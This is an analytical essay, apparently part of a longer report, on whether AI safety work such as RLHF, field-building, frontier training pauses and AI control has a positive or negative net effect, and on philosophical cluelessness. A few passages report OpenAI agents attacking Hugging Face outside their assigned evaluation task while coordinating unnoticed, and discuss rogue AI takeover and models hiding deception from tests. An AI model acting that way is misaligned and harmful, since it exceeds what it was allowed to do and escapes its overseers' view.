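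| It also removes faults nobody looks for | Whether it removes faults that an independent team has planted in secret | Months, for present models | Planted faults survive as often as before |
| Failures grow gradually | Failures in successive generations of models | Years | A severe failure with no milder one before it |

The foundation could begin with the second link by asking laboratories what they would do without the training. If a laboratory would release its model anyway, r stays the same and any fall in k is a gain.

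Without such checks, people tend to judge the balance by argument. Researchers sometimes defend their work by claiming that it advances capabilities but advances alignment more. A reply to *A note about differential technological development* objects that most of the possible benefits to alignment have not happened yet. People can therefore reach either sign by argument, and will be tempted to conclude that their own work is good.

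### The debate over human feedback

The longest-running dispute of this kind concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce answers that people would rate highly. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, hoping to make AI safer. He defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) against the charge that it had done net harm.

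He argued that researchers can hardly work on difficult alignment problems until they have put the basic solutions into practice, and that the same ingredients go into more ambitious methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. He also thought that avoiding RLHF would have gained little time, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then rushed to invest when they noticed their mistake. He expected most of the valuable safety work to happen once systems were close to being dangerous, because only then could researchers study realistic examples of the problems.

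Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier, and he thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between it and the older GPT-3. He said ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and had affected AI development about as much as $10 billion of investment would.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Why ChatGPT succeeded | Mostly a convenient interface and wide access | At least half due to RLHF |
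| Extra AI investment from ChatGPT | First rejected $10 billion, then accepted it as 2–5% of a broad total | $10 billion |
| How much sooner advanced AI arrives because of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

The argument about money was partly a misunderstanding. Habryka's figure of $200 billion to $500 billion covered all AI investment in 2023, and Christiano had not realised the definition was so broad. They still disagreed about time, because Habryka thought the additional money would go more directly towards advanced AI than most investment does. He also worried that large companies would be less careful than the laboratories then in the lead.

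Two comparisons offered some evidence on whether RLHF mattered commercially. OpenAI had trained one version of GPT-3.5 with supervised methods and a later one with RLHF, and Christiano had seen side-by-side tests that showed a real but modest difference, though the versions may have differed in other ways. Microsoft then released a chatbot for its Bing search engine, known as Sydney, which became notorious for its hostile behaviour. Habryka relied on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that RLHF could make the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. Another commenter noted that average scores on ordinary tests are a poor guide to how a chatbot behaves when users set out to abuse it, so Christiano and Habryka could both have been right about what they had seen.

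Whether other people would have developed RLHF anyway could not settle the sign of Christiano's work on it. One critic reasoned that the work was neutral if they would have, and harmful if not. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or differently, matters even when someone else would have done it later, and that harms have to be weighed against benefits. He guessed that his work had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He did not think a week's acceleration did major harm, because so few people were working to reduce the risks at the time. He conceded that he could have waited. He had expected methods such as debate to start working on much smaller models than they did, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude.

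Training on human preferences has since become an ordinary part of post-training. That fits Christiano's view that companies would have adopted it eventually, but it doesn't show how long that would have taken.

His claim that stronger models would make better subjects for safety research has held up well. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said much the same in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He compared studying alignment on 2023 models to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and called current models an almost endless source of insight.

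The critics can point to July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The attack was unrelated to their assigned task. According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI had been training models for months while they shared what amounted to a message board, and noticed this only after the attack. Years of preference training had made models useful enough to deploy widely but had not prevented the attack.

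The incident is also some evidence that failures are gradual. Nobody was hurt, the economic damage was small, and laboratories responded. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over the whole internet. The net effect of alignment research that makes products usable may depend on whether developers can fix such a flaw in the time between the mild failure and the severe one.

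### Building the AI safety field

Funders also pay for courses, conferences, student groups and fellowships that bring people into AI safety. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has a team for this work that gave away more than $150 million in 2025. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by a member of that team, argues that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety nearly doubles their own lifetime impact. This holds only if such friends can be persuaded and the work they end up doing is good.

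The team surveyed people in 2020 and 2023 to find out whether recruitment works. Each time, it asked a few hundred people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had shaped their careers. Respondents included employees of AI laboratories, staff of safety organisations and promising newcomers. The team also asked them to name, without prompting, the four most important influences on their current path. The 2023 survey received 329 responses.

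| Influence named in the top four, 2023 | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 25% | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% | 66 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% | 38 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% | 37 |

Of the respondents, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. The grantmaker advises caution because the team found respondents ad hoc, partly through the organisations whose influence it was measuring. Respondents also knew who was asking, which may have brought the funder's grantees to mind. The answers mostly describe events between 2020 and 2022, so they are a poor guide to what works now.

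The survey also had no comparison group. It left out people who attended a student group and then went into other fields, as well as people who would have found AI safety without any group. Even a perfect survey of this kind would measure only whether programmes change careers, so it could show that the team's grants had a large effect but not whether that effect was good.

The grantmaker acknowledges that recruitment can do harm by misrepresenting ideas to the public, alienating potential allies or giving influence to the wrong people. One example given is Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder later convicted of fraud. The grantmaker still judges that the benefits have been substantially larger than the harm.

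A commenter raised a more serious objection. On a loose reading, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of efforts to get people to worry about extinction risks, and if they count as products of field-building, then field-building has probably been strongly harmful so far. Habryka replied that anyone who counts the costs so broadly must count the benefits as broadly, including a public record of having taken the problem seriously for many years and a community that people can turn to as the danger becomes obvious. He thought these might outweigh the acceleration of AI development, though he also found it plausible that the total was negative. The grantmaker, who agreed with most of his reasoning, thought that without the movement the world would have faced the same risks only slightly later and with less preparation.

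It is also disputed whether founding a laboratory was harmful at all. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei claims that Anthropic lowers the risk from the whole industry by making other companies compete on safety. He tells new recruits to inform the companies they turned down of the responsible practice that attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in it. But he admits that a company has the most influence when it leads, and that its lead also speeds up the field. thezvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as safety, which is a bad trade if the safety practices are inadequate.

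Job placements are easier to measure. MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, reported that 49% of its alumni were working on alignment or on controlling AI systems, another 29% were doing independent alignment research, and 1.4% were working on capabilities. Leaving out the independent researchers, that is about 35 alumni in safety jobs for each one in capabilities. Someone at MATS, citing its long-run career data, put the ratio at 8 to 1. The two figures may rest on different definitions of these jobs, or people may move towards capabilities over time.

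The ratio determines the sign only when combined with an estimate of how many capabilities researchers one safety researcher offsets. Suppose one capabilities researcher does as much harm as one safety researcher does good. With eight safety jobs for every capabilities job, MATS would do net good as long as fewer than about 44% of the jobs classed as safety were as harmful as capabilities jobs. One critic thought many might be, because a method that aligns today's models but fails on later ones mostly speeds up progress. The person at MATS thought that one new safety researcher made up for about 100 new capabilities researchers, because the safety field is so much smaller. At that rate, the programme would do net good even if nine in ten of its safety jobs were as harmful as capabilities jobs.

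The argument about the leading companies depends just as much on the exchange rate between capabilities researchers and safety researchers. If a company drew 5,000 additional people into capabilities research, they would cancel the work of 50 safety researchers at the MATS rate of 100 to one, or of 5,000 safety researchers at a rate of one to one. Nobody has measured the rate, and a survey of careers could not measure it.

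A funder can still learn something useful within a year or two, since newcomers often start doing useful work within a year of getting involved, according to the grantmaker. A programme with more good applicants than places could choose among them by lottery, then compare the jobs of those who got in with the jobs of those who didn't. If the programme sent as many additional people into capabilities as into safety, the funder could stop paying for it without first resolving disputes about the field's history.

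Habryka expects some field-building to be very good and some very bad, and thinks he can tell them apart in advance. In his view, the bad kind leads people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or becoming powerful themselves, while the good kind helps others understand what is happening. He offered to register predictions. A funder could record them for a set of programmes now and check them against job placements later, which would test the part of his view about where people go.

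### Slowing frontier AI

The main argument for slowing the development of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, is that safety research would have time to catch up. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when there was little to study, but makes sense now. In his September essay he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment. He does not want a full stop, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits.

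One objection to a company pausing alone is that the lead passes to someone less careful. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gave the example of a careful company that thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it stays in front and a 60% chance if a rival does. If stopping alone gives the rival the lead, it lowers the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. According to a summary by Fudan University, a report reached the same conclusion about a pause by a single laboratory and proposed a verified joint pause across several countries instead.

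Suppose a joint slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 90%, and let c be the probability that the rivals join after the careful company stops. Stopping then gives a 60 + 30c per cent chance of a good outcome, which is better than the 80% chance from continuing only if c is more than two-thirds. But a sceptic who thinks the careful company is only slightly safer than its rivals, at 65% against 60%, would want it to stop if c were above one-sixth. If both agreed on a value of c between one-sixth and two-thirds, the sceptic would think a pause helps, while someone who accepts the 80% figure would think it does harm.

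If c is 50%, the company carries on by default. Learning in advance what its rivals would do would raise the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 85%. The company could get the same improvement without any study by pledging to stop only if everyone else does, provided others believe the pledge and can verify compliance. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, says Anthropic will never have to keep the pledge of this kind it made in June 2026, because some rival will always refuse to stop.

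Another objection is that progress may accumulate during a pause. Developers who stop training large models still gain better chips and ideas, and can use them all at once afterwards. Christiano made this argument about investment. He would rather the first transformative systems came from $10 billion training runs than $1 billion ones, because lower spending leaves more room for a sudden jump. If developers make up all the lost ground after a pause, it gives society extra time only while systems are weak, not once they are dangerous.

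### What the 2026 pauses revealed

Companies tested parts of these arguments during 2026. In February, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The July attack on Hugging Face changed attitudes toward pausing. A public letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" had called for preparations for a possible slowdown, and in August Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks. That month, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the leading companies seemed to have paused, although no formal agreement required it.

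Amodei's September essay asked for external evaluators inside each company, then coordination among democratic countries, then an attempt at global coordination. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that frontier AI development needed to slow. President Trump was sceptical. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns. In the same month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its strongest models.

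On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). He said the company wanted better security and alignment first, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, he wants a law requiring such a wait of 60 to 90 days for all frontier companies.

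These events showed fairly clearly that companies can stop training and start again, so a short pause is much easier to reverse than most of the foundation's options. That makes trying one less risky. The February change showed that a pledge to pause is also easy to reverse.

Outsiders found it harder to tell whether a pause had happened. Tech Trenches pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see the day training began. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have moved on to post-training anyway, in which case the delay changed little. The best evidence against this is Anthropic's October filing for its stock-market listing, which said that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even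 Tech Trenches believes there was some delay. Anthropic says it has since begun working with embedded evaluators, who could check the next such claim.

Rivals' responses were the most important link, and the evidence on them is ambiguous. Several companies held something back within a few months of each other, but OpenAI's first pause followed an attack by its own agents, and Meta cited its own concerns. Each might have done the same even if no other company had paused. On the day of Amodei's November essay, OpenAI proposed a ceiling on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods improved. According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of its report, the proposal left open the government's role and the penalty for breaking the rules. OpenAI wants to measure intelligence by how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist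 admitted that laboratories calculate this differently. If rivals' measurements can't be compared, the ceiling would be hard to enforce.

The companies disclosed more about how they used the time. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and related teams, was moving more than 100 others, and had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. These figures measure effort, and they would support the case for pausing more strongly if Anthropic had published an alignment or security test that its models failed in November and the score that would let training begin. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied in January, but it alone decides what counts as satisfactory.

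The pauses set the companies back competitively, though nobody has calculated by how much. OpenAI said in its November statement, reported in Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its model Mythos from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead he thinks American companies have over Chinese ones, which he puts at 6 to 12 months at most. Anthropic's share price rose on the day of the announcement, but a stock index was adding the company that day, which obliged some funds to buy its shares.

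None of the pauses tested whether a lead passes to less careful developers, since no laboratory stopped long enough to lose its position permanently. They were also poor tests of whether progress accumulates during a pause. UA.News reports that Anthropic continued smaller experiments during the delay, which Amodei expected to make up for some of the lost time but by no means all. Once the next model appears, outsiders could compare it with the trend of earlier ones. If it came six weeks late and was no better than expected, the pause would have delayed progress by about six weeks, or by less if the model was further ahead than the trend predicted.

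Even clear answers would apply only to short pauses. The 2026 training pauses lasted weeks, and Amodei's argument concerns a year or two. A six-week delay might help because it is long enough to repair security and too short for rivals to overtake, while a two-year delay by the same company could let them take the lead. The six-week delay might also do nothing, because alignment research takes longer than that to produce results. Christiano predicted that concern would lead developers to delay by 3 to 6 months if the risks looked significant but subtle. Anthropic held back Mythos for four months, which is within that range, but the training pauses were shorter.

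Competitors who agree to a joint pause may be breaking laws against cartels, and UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. This obstacle would be relatively easy to investigate, since a legal opinion takes weeks, and the answer bears directly on c. Congress may not change the law quickly, because Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, opposes a slowdown, and critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from competitors. If companies cannot legally coordinate by themselves, a laboratory that stops in the hope that others will agree to join is relying on Congress to change the law.

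## When the evidence may not settle the sign at all

A legal opinion on a joint pause would arrive within weeks but would not show whether the pause leaves the world better off in the long run. A study can fail to settle an intervention's sign because the available tests are too weak, the answer comes too late, or nobody knows how to weigh the considerations on each side. People who say a sign "can't be known" often don't say which they mean, though the remedies differ.

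The foundation can sometimes overcome the practical problem of a weak test by repeating it. A single test that is right only 55% of the time is useless to the foundation. But if the errors are independent, three unfavourable results in a row would lower its credence that the programme helps from 0.6 to about 0.45, and it would abandon the programme. Repetition helps much less if every test has the same blind spot, for example if the trained models have learned to hide their deception from all the tests.

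Evidence can also come too late. Only a two-year pause could fully show what rivals do during one, and by then the company has already taken the risk. When a study doesn't require taking the risk first, doing it faster or starting it earlier would help.

Cluelessness is harder to remedy. Someone may have read all the relevant research, have plenty of time, and still see serious reasons to think a programme does good and serious reasons to think it does harm, with no way to tell which are weightier. Perfect information would still be worth a great deal to this person, but any feasible study is worth less, because its results may leave the reasons just as hard to weigh. The answer may therefore be important even if every feasible study looks worthless.

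### Simple and complex cluelessness

The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that anyone who judges actions by their consequences faces this problem everywhere, because people cannot foresee most consequences. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) illustrates the worry with the story of Johann Kühberger, a priest who as a boy had saved another boy from drowning in the Danube. Kühberger said that the boy he saved was Adolf Hitler.

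Greaves explains in *Cluelessness* (2016) that even trivial acts have enormous consequences. Helping an old woman across the road delays a few other people by seconds, which changes whom they meet and when some of them conceive a child. Different children are then born, and they do different things for the rest of their lives. The effects therefore don't die away, as some earlier philosophers had hoped they would. They are also unlikely to cancel out. If each effect adds or subtracts one unit of value at random, the total after 10,000 effects will be about 80 units from zero on average, and this distance keeps growing with the square root of the number of effects. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping the woman will in fact turn out better than walking on.

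Comparing the acts' expected value avoids this difficulty. Helping the woman could lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but for every such story there is an equally plausible one about walking past her. The unforeseeable effects therefore cancel out in expectation, so the act with the greater foreseeable benefit has the higher expected value. Greaves calls these cases simple cluelessness and does not consider them a problem.

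Greaves's reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, under which people should give equal credence to possibilities when their evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejects the principle because it can contradict itself. For example, someone who knows only that a book's cover is a single colour could give "red" a credence of one half, because the cover is either red or not, or one tenth, because they can list ten colours. Greaves replies that the contradiction only rules out the unrestricted principle. She thinks some restricted version must be right, since statisticians use something like it when they interpret medical trials. But the discussion note *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

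Complex cluelessness arises when there are reasons to think one act's unforeseeable effects will be systematically better than another's, reasons to think they will be worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. Greaves gives the example of the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bed nets. Charity evaluators mostly count the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. But saving children also changes the size of the population, both directly and by altering how many children families choose to have. Some people argue that a larger population would be good, and others that the world already has too many people. Foreign money for health care might also weaken citizens' demands on their own governments. These effects could be larger than the benefit to the children, and the arguments about overpopulation and political pressure are not symmetrical, so we can't assume the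 effects cancel out.

Much the same holds for the foundation's programme. One argument is that visible faults delay dangerous releases, and another is that each repaired fault teaches developers how to repair the next. These are different kinds of argument, based on different evidence. In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Lewis (2023) disputes some of the conclusions that philosophers draw from cluelessness, but similarly describes people as knowing little about the distant consequences of their actions, yet enough to doubt that these cancel out neatly.

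### Imprecise credences and the maximality rule

Greaves allows that the right response may be to deny that such cases are special. On this view, each person somehow settles on a credence and then picks the option with the highest expected value. But she also explores the idea that evidence can be too mixed to support any single number. A person's beliefs may then be imprecise, and a set of probability distributions represents them better than a single one.

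Suppose the foundation can say only that its credence in a positive sign lies between 0.3 and 0.7. It thinks its evidence rules out the numbers outside that range but gives no reason to prefer any number inside it, so there is no single correct credence to find. If scaling would gain 100 points with a positive sign and lose 100 with a negative one, its expected value ranges from −40 to +40 points.

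Mogensen defends the maximality rule for such cases. Under this rule, an option is permissible if no other option has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. Scaling has a higher expected value than abandoning under some of the foundation's credences and a lower one under others, so the foundation may do either.

Perfect information is worth at least 30 points at every credence in this range, and 50 points at a credence of 0.5. But if the best available study is right 65% of the time, a favourable result would move the range to roughly 0.44 to 0.81, and an unfavourable one to roughly 0.19 to 0.56. Both ranges include credences on either side of 0.5, so the sign would still be indeterminate. A study would have to be right more than 70% of the time to settle the choice, or more than 95% of the time if the range ran from 0.05 to 0.95.

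Having no preference in this sense differs from being indifferent. Someone who is exactly indifferent between two options will switch to whichever gets slightly better. If the foundation found that the programme would also do 5 points of certain good, the expected value of scaling would range from −35 to +45, and the foundation would still have no preference. This distinction bears on whether clueless altruists should be indifferent between all their options, a question raised in *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, a forum discussion of his paper. They would have no impartial reason to favour one option over another, and a small improvement to one would not usually give them such a reason.

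Mogensen applies the rule to a choice that many people find easy. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 to give a seriously ill child a special experience. By GiveWell's 2018 estimates, the same money spent on bed nets would do as much good as preventing between two and ten deaths of young children. But if the nets' indirect effects are much larger than this and nobody can weigh them, some reasonable probability distributions will favour the wish, and someone who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the nets. Mogensen presents this as a challenge that altruists should face, and leaves open whether they can meet it.

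The rule has a known defect when there are three or more options. Suppose option A is worth 10 points under one distribution and 0 under the other, option B is worth 0 and 10, and option C is worth 4 under both. Neither A nor B beats C under both distributions, so the rule permits C, although C is never the best choice.

Another objection is that the verdict can depend on exactly where the range ends. If the foundation's range were 0.49 to 0.7, the expected value of scaling would run from −2 to +40 and its sign would be indeterminate. If the range started at 0.51, scaling would be better than abandoning. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* argues that no sharp line separates plausible distributions from implausible ones, so a verdict that changes when one extreme distribution is included can depend on an arbitrary choice. This objection is strong when most of the range lies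 on one side of 0.5, but much weaker when the range is as balanced as 0.3 to 0.7.

### Considerations nobody has thought of

The examples so far concern reasons that people already know about. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also described crucial considerations, which are ideas or facts, perhaps not yet noticed, that would reverse or greatly change a judgment of what to do. His example was whether to develop nanotechnology, where one consideration after another changes the answer. If a judgment has reversed several times, there is some reason to expect it to reverse again.

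Unawareness is the wider condition of having missed some possible consequences altogether, or having only a coarse idea of them. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) gives the example of campaigning for the welfare of AI systems. Suppose a campaigner realises for the first time that public sympathy might make it easier for hostile AIs to take power. She should become more pessimistic about the campaign. Whether she should also expect the considerations she still hasn't noticed to be worse than she had assumed, and by how much, depends on how likely she was to notice bad possibilities and good ones. She has almost no evidence about that. People who like to act may think mostly of reasons for acting, while timid people may think mostly of dangers. Friends, reading and chance also affect what occurs to anyone.

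Dividing the future into ever finer categories doesn't remove the problem. Ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI systems can suffer, already give 1,024 combinations of answers. Within each combination, the campaign might still prevent cruelty to AI systems or undermine people's control over them, and knowing the answers isn't enough to tell which effect is larger.

### DiGiovanni's three premises

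From this, DiGiovanni concludes that impartial altruism currently gives nobody a reason to prefer one course of action to another. Impartial altruism is the aim of doing as much good as possible for everyone, wherever and whenever they live. He restated the argument as three premises in *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, June 2026).

Under the normative premise, someone who prefers A to B because it does more good overall is justified only if she has grounds for expecting that an idealised version of herself, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value. A rule of thumb that favours A isn't enough.

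The premise is that a sufficiently coarse understanding of options A and B gives a decision-maker no grounds for ranking them. In that case, the options are incomparable, and she should not assign either one a precise expected value or force herself to guess which is better.

The empirical premise is that people's understanding of the consequences of their actions really is that coarse. If all three premises hold, nobody is justified in preferring any action to another on grounds of impartial good. Other reasons for choosing remain, and DiGiovanni mentions honesty and compassion. For example, a foundation could still refuse to fund fraud without claiming to know the effect on the distant future.

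### A model of work on AI control

To show how the empirical premise applies to safety work, DiGiovanni models the effect of working on AI control, research on preventing AI systems from doing serious harm even if they try to. He assumes that one set of values may soon become permanently dominant, or "locked in", before civilisation spreads through space. Control work matters because it changes the probability of each outcome. The table gives his ranges, in arbitrary units of value.

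| Long-run outcome | Change in probability due to the work | Value of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lock-in by rogue AI that has disempowered humans | −0.02 to +0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| Lock-in by relatively benevolent humans | −0.005 to +0.01 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Lock-in by relatively malevolent humans | whatever makes the four changes add up to 0 | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Anything else | −0.021 to +0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

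Each range reflects competing possibilities. Control work might reduce the risk of a rogue takeover, but it might also make companies complacent or speed up AI development. It might affect the race between countries, and so the chance of a war with new weapons. The ranges of value overlap because nobody knows how much human values would differ from those of AIs after long reflection. DiGiovanni says he made the numbers up, and argues that narrower ranges would be even more arbitrary.

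The net effect is the sum, across outcomes, of each outcome's change in probability multiplied by its value. The two totals below use the same changes in probability and differ only in the value they assign to a future that benevolent humans control.

| Outcome | Change in probability | Value, favourable case | Product | Value, unfavourable case | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | −0.020 | 0.7 | −0.0140 | 0.7 | −0.0140 |
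| Benevolent humans | +0.010 | 2.0 | +0.0200 | 0.2 | +0.0020 |
| Malevolent humans | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.0002 | −0.2 | −0.0002 |
| Anything else | +0.009 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | | +0.0058 | | −0.0122 |

In both cases the work cuts the chance of a rogue takeover by two percentage points, as its supporters want. It is harmful in the unfavourable case because a rogue AI's future is worth more than the futures that replace it. With the other numbers fixed, the sign changes when the benevolent future is worth 1.42, about twice as much as the rogue one. Assuming that benevolent humans would do at least as well as rogue AI is therefore not enough to make the work beneficial. If both futures were worth 0.7, the total would still be −0.0072, because almost half of the displaced probability goes to other outcomes, which have no value here.

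The sign can also change because the work fails to do what its supporters intend. In another pair of cases, a rogue future is worth 0 and "anything else" is worth 0.5. The total is +0.0005 when the work lowers the chance of a rogue takeover by half a percentage point, and −0.0045 when it raises that chance by the same amount and takes the added probability from "anything else". In a final pair, "anything else" is slightly bad and the work always lowers the chance of a rogue takeover by 0.2 percentage points. The total is +0.0010 if all of that probability goes to benevolent humans and −0.0003 if four-fifths of it goes to "anything else".

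He also gives a simpler example, in which people agree about much more. Benevolent control is better than rogue AI, which is better than malevolent control, and an intervention moves 10% of the probability from rogue AI to benevolent humans and only 1% from rogue AI to malevolent humans. If these three futures have values B, R and M respectively, the net effect is 0.1(B − R) − 0.01(R − M), which is negative if the drop from R to M is more than ten times the rise from R to B. With R = 0.7 and M = −0.5, both within the ranges of the first model, the effect is +0.118 if B is 2 and −0.007 if B is 0.75. The sign is therefore uncertain even though the intervention moves ten times as much probability to the better outcome as to the worse one.

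These totals show that the ranges allow either sign, but not that the ranges are right. DiGiovanni also assumes for simplicity that the values of the different futures are independent, so any value of one can occur with any value of another. If the same unknown facts would make both human and AI futures better or worse, some of the combinations that produce a negative total would be implausible. Anyone who wants to reject the result has to say which combinations to exclude and why.

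### Does the argument prove too much?

One response is to reject the argument because its conclusion is implausible. DiGiovanni reports that the philosopher Richard Chappell thinks some acts so obviously do more good than others that people should reject any argument to the contrary. Philosophers often answer general scepticism this way. If an argument implies that nobody knows whether they have hands, most people conclude that one of its premises is false, even if they can't say which. An argument that gives altruists no reason to prefer feeding hungry children to burning the money looks similar. Critics have also imagined a For Malaria Foundation, which would spread the disease, and find it absurd that a benevolent person might as well support it.

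DiGiovanni replies that nobody can simply see which act has the better total consequences, since that is just a matter of how all the consequences weigh up. A person's confidence in the verdict should therefore depend on her confidence in the weighing. He can also explain why the verdict feels so obvious, because compassion favours feeding the children and the argument doesn't dispute compassion. This is a good answer to someone who only has a strong feeling that feeding children is right. It is weaker against someone who also treats a considered judgment about total consequences as evidence about them. Neither side has shown whether such judgments are reliable.

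The AI researcher Richard Ngo makes a more specific version of the charge. Ordinary decisions also involve possibilities nobody has thought of and consequences nobody can model precisely, so he asks why people should be clueless about doing good if they aren't clueless about those decisions. DiGiovanni answers that a comparison fails only when it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details. Someone eating a sandwich understands roughly how food works and has eaten thousands of sandwiches safely, so nothing she has overlooked is likely to matter. No one has comparable experience of civilisations with AI far more capable than humans.

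By this standard, cluelessness is a matter of degree. An AI intervention could have a determinate sign for someone who cares only about accidents in the next decade, but an indeterminate one for someone who cares about the next million years. Similarly, the odds in Wiblin's interview with Karnofsky were better for the next few decades than for the very long run. But DiGiovanni gives no precise threshold, and his critics can reasonably ask why he considers us clueless about every real attempt to do impartial good, rather than only some of them.

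*A case for ignoring unawareness* disputes the normative premise, arguing that people can have reasons based on consequences for preferring an action even if its expected value is not higher under every distribution, and that they can favour simple, robust arguments over complicated ones. DiGiovanni responds to appeals to rules of thumb by asking why following the rule should lead to better total consequences. Supporters must either answer, which returns them to weighing consequences, or give a different account of what makes a choice rational.

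### Whether credences should be precise

The most technical objection targets the conceptual premise. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the 2026 essay, cites the philosopher Adam Elga's argument that rational people have precise credences. Elga uses a pair of bets, which the foundation's range of 0.3 to 0.7 can illustrate. The first bet pays $15 if the programme does good and costs $10 if it does harm, so its expected value runs from −$2.50 to +$7.50. The second pays $15 if the programme does harm and costs $10 if it does good, and has the same range of expected values. Under the maximality rule, the foundation may turn down each bet as it is offered. But anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5, so a rule that permits refusing both seems defective.

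A defender of imprecise credences can reply that the rule also permits taking both bets. If the foundation knows that both are coming, accepting both beats refusing both under every distribution, so it should plan to accept both and stick to that plan. A related argument shows that people who treat some options as incomparable can lose money through a series of trades. DiGiovanni answers that this argument assumes a person must judge each choice without regard to the rest of the sequence, which he finds less plausible than his own premise. A drawback of his answer is that the right choice now can depend on past choices.

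Lewis and the researcher Carl Shulman raise another, practical objection. They claim that people who commit to precise numbers make better decisions than people who don't. Lewis also points out that forecasters do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions, often after little thought, and expects guesses about which actions do good to have some value too. DiGiovanni answers that saying which decisions are "better" already requires some precise way of averaging over cases. He accepts that the forecasting record is weak evidence in favour of people's guesses about doing good, but sees no clear way to weigh it against the reasons to think those guesses track something other than the truth.

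Forecasters can learn whether they were right about the date of an election or the end of a war, but nobody has ever checked a forecast of the value of a civilisation that AI controls. A good record on questions that can be checked gives some reason to trust estimates of how laboratories will react to the foundation's programme over the next two years, and much less reason to trust estimates of what those reactions will mean for the distant future.

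The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that people have to act whatever their beliefs, and that acting under uncertainty amounts to making a bet. If a gunman forces someone to guess the minute at which an event will happen, she should guess as well as she can. DiGiovanni agrees that she must choose, but says that having to choose doesn't give her an impartial reason to prefer one option over another.

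One difficulty remains, which DiGiovanni says his original series of essays did not directly address. Suppose two programmes are incomparable. A coin toss decides which goes into the left envelope and which into the right, and then $1 is added to the left one. Before opening them, the foundation should prefer the left envelope, because under every distribution it is worth $1 more on average. Yet the foundation knows that it will have no preference after opening them, however the coin fell, because $1 is too little to make either programme better than the other. It therefore has a preference that it knows its better-informed self will not share, and many philosophers think that people should defer to their better-informed selves. DiGiovanni replies that principles of deference are not about the actual consequences of the options, so they can't provide the impartial reason that his normative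 premise demands. This reply protects the premise, but it is still odd for the foundation to hold a preference that it knows it will lose.

People can accept imprecise credences without accepting the rest of the argument. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, an earlier essay defending indeterminate beliefs, DiGiovanni concedes that such beliefs don't by themselves imply large changes in which causes people should support. The implications depend on how wide the ranges of credences are.

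### How wide are the ranges?

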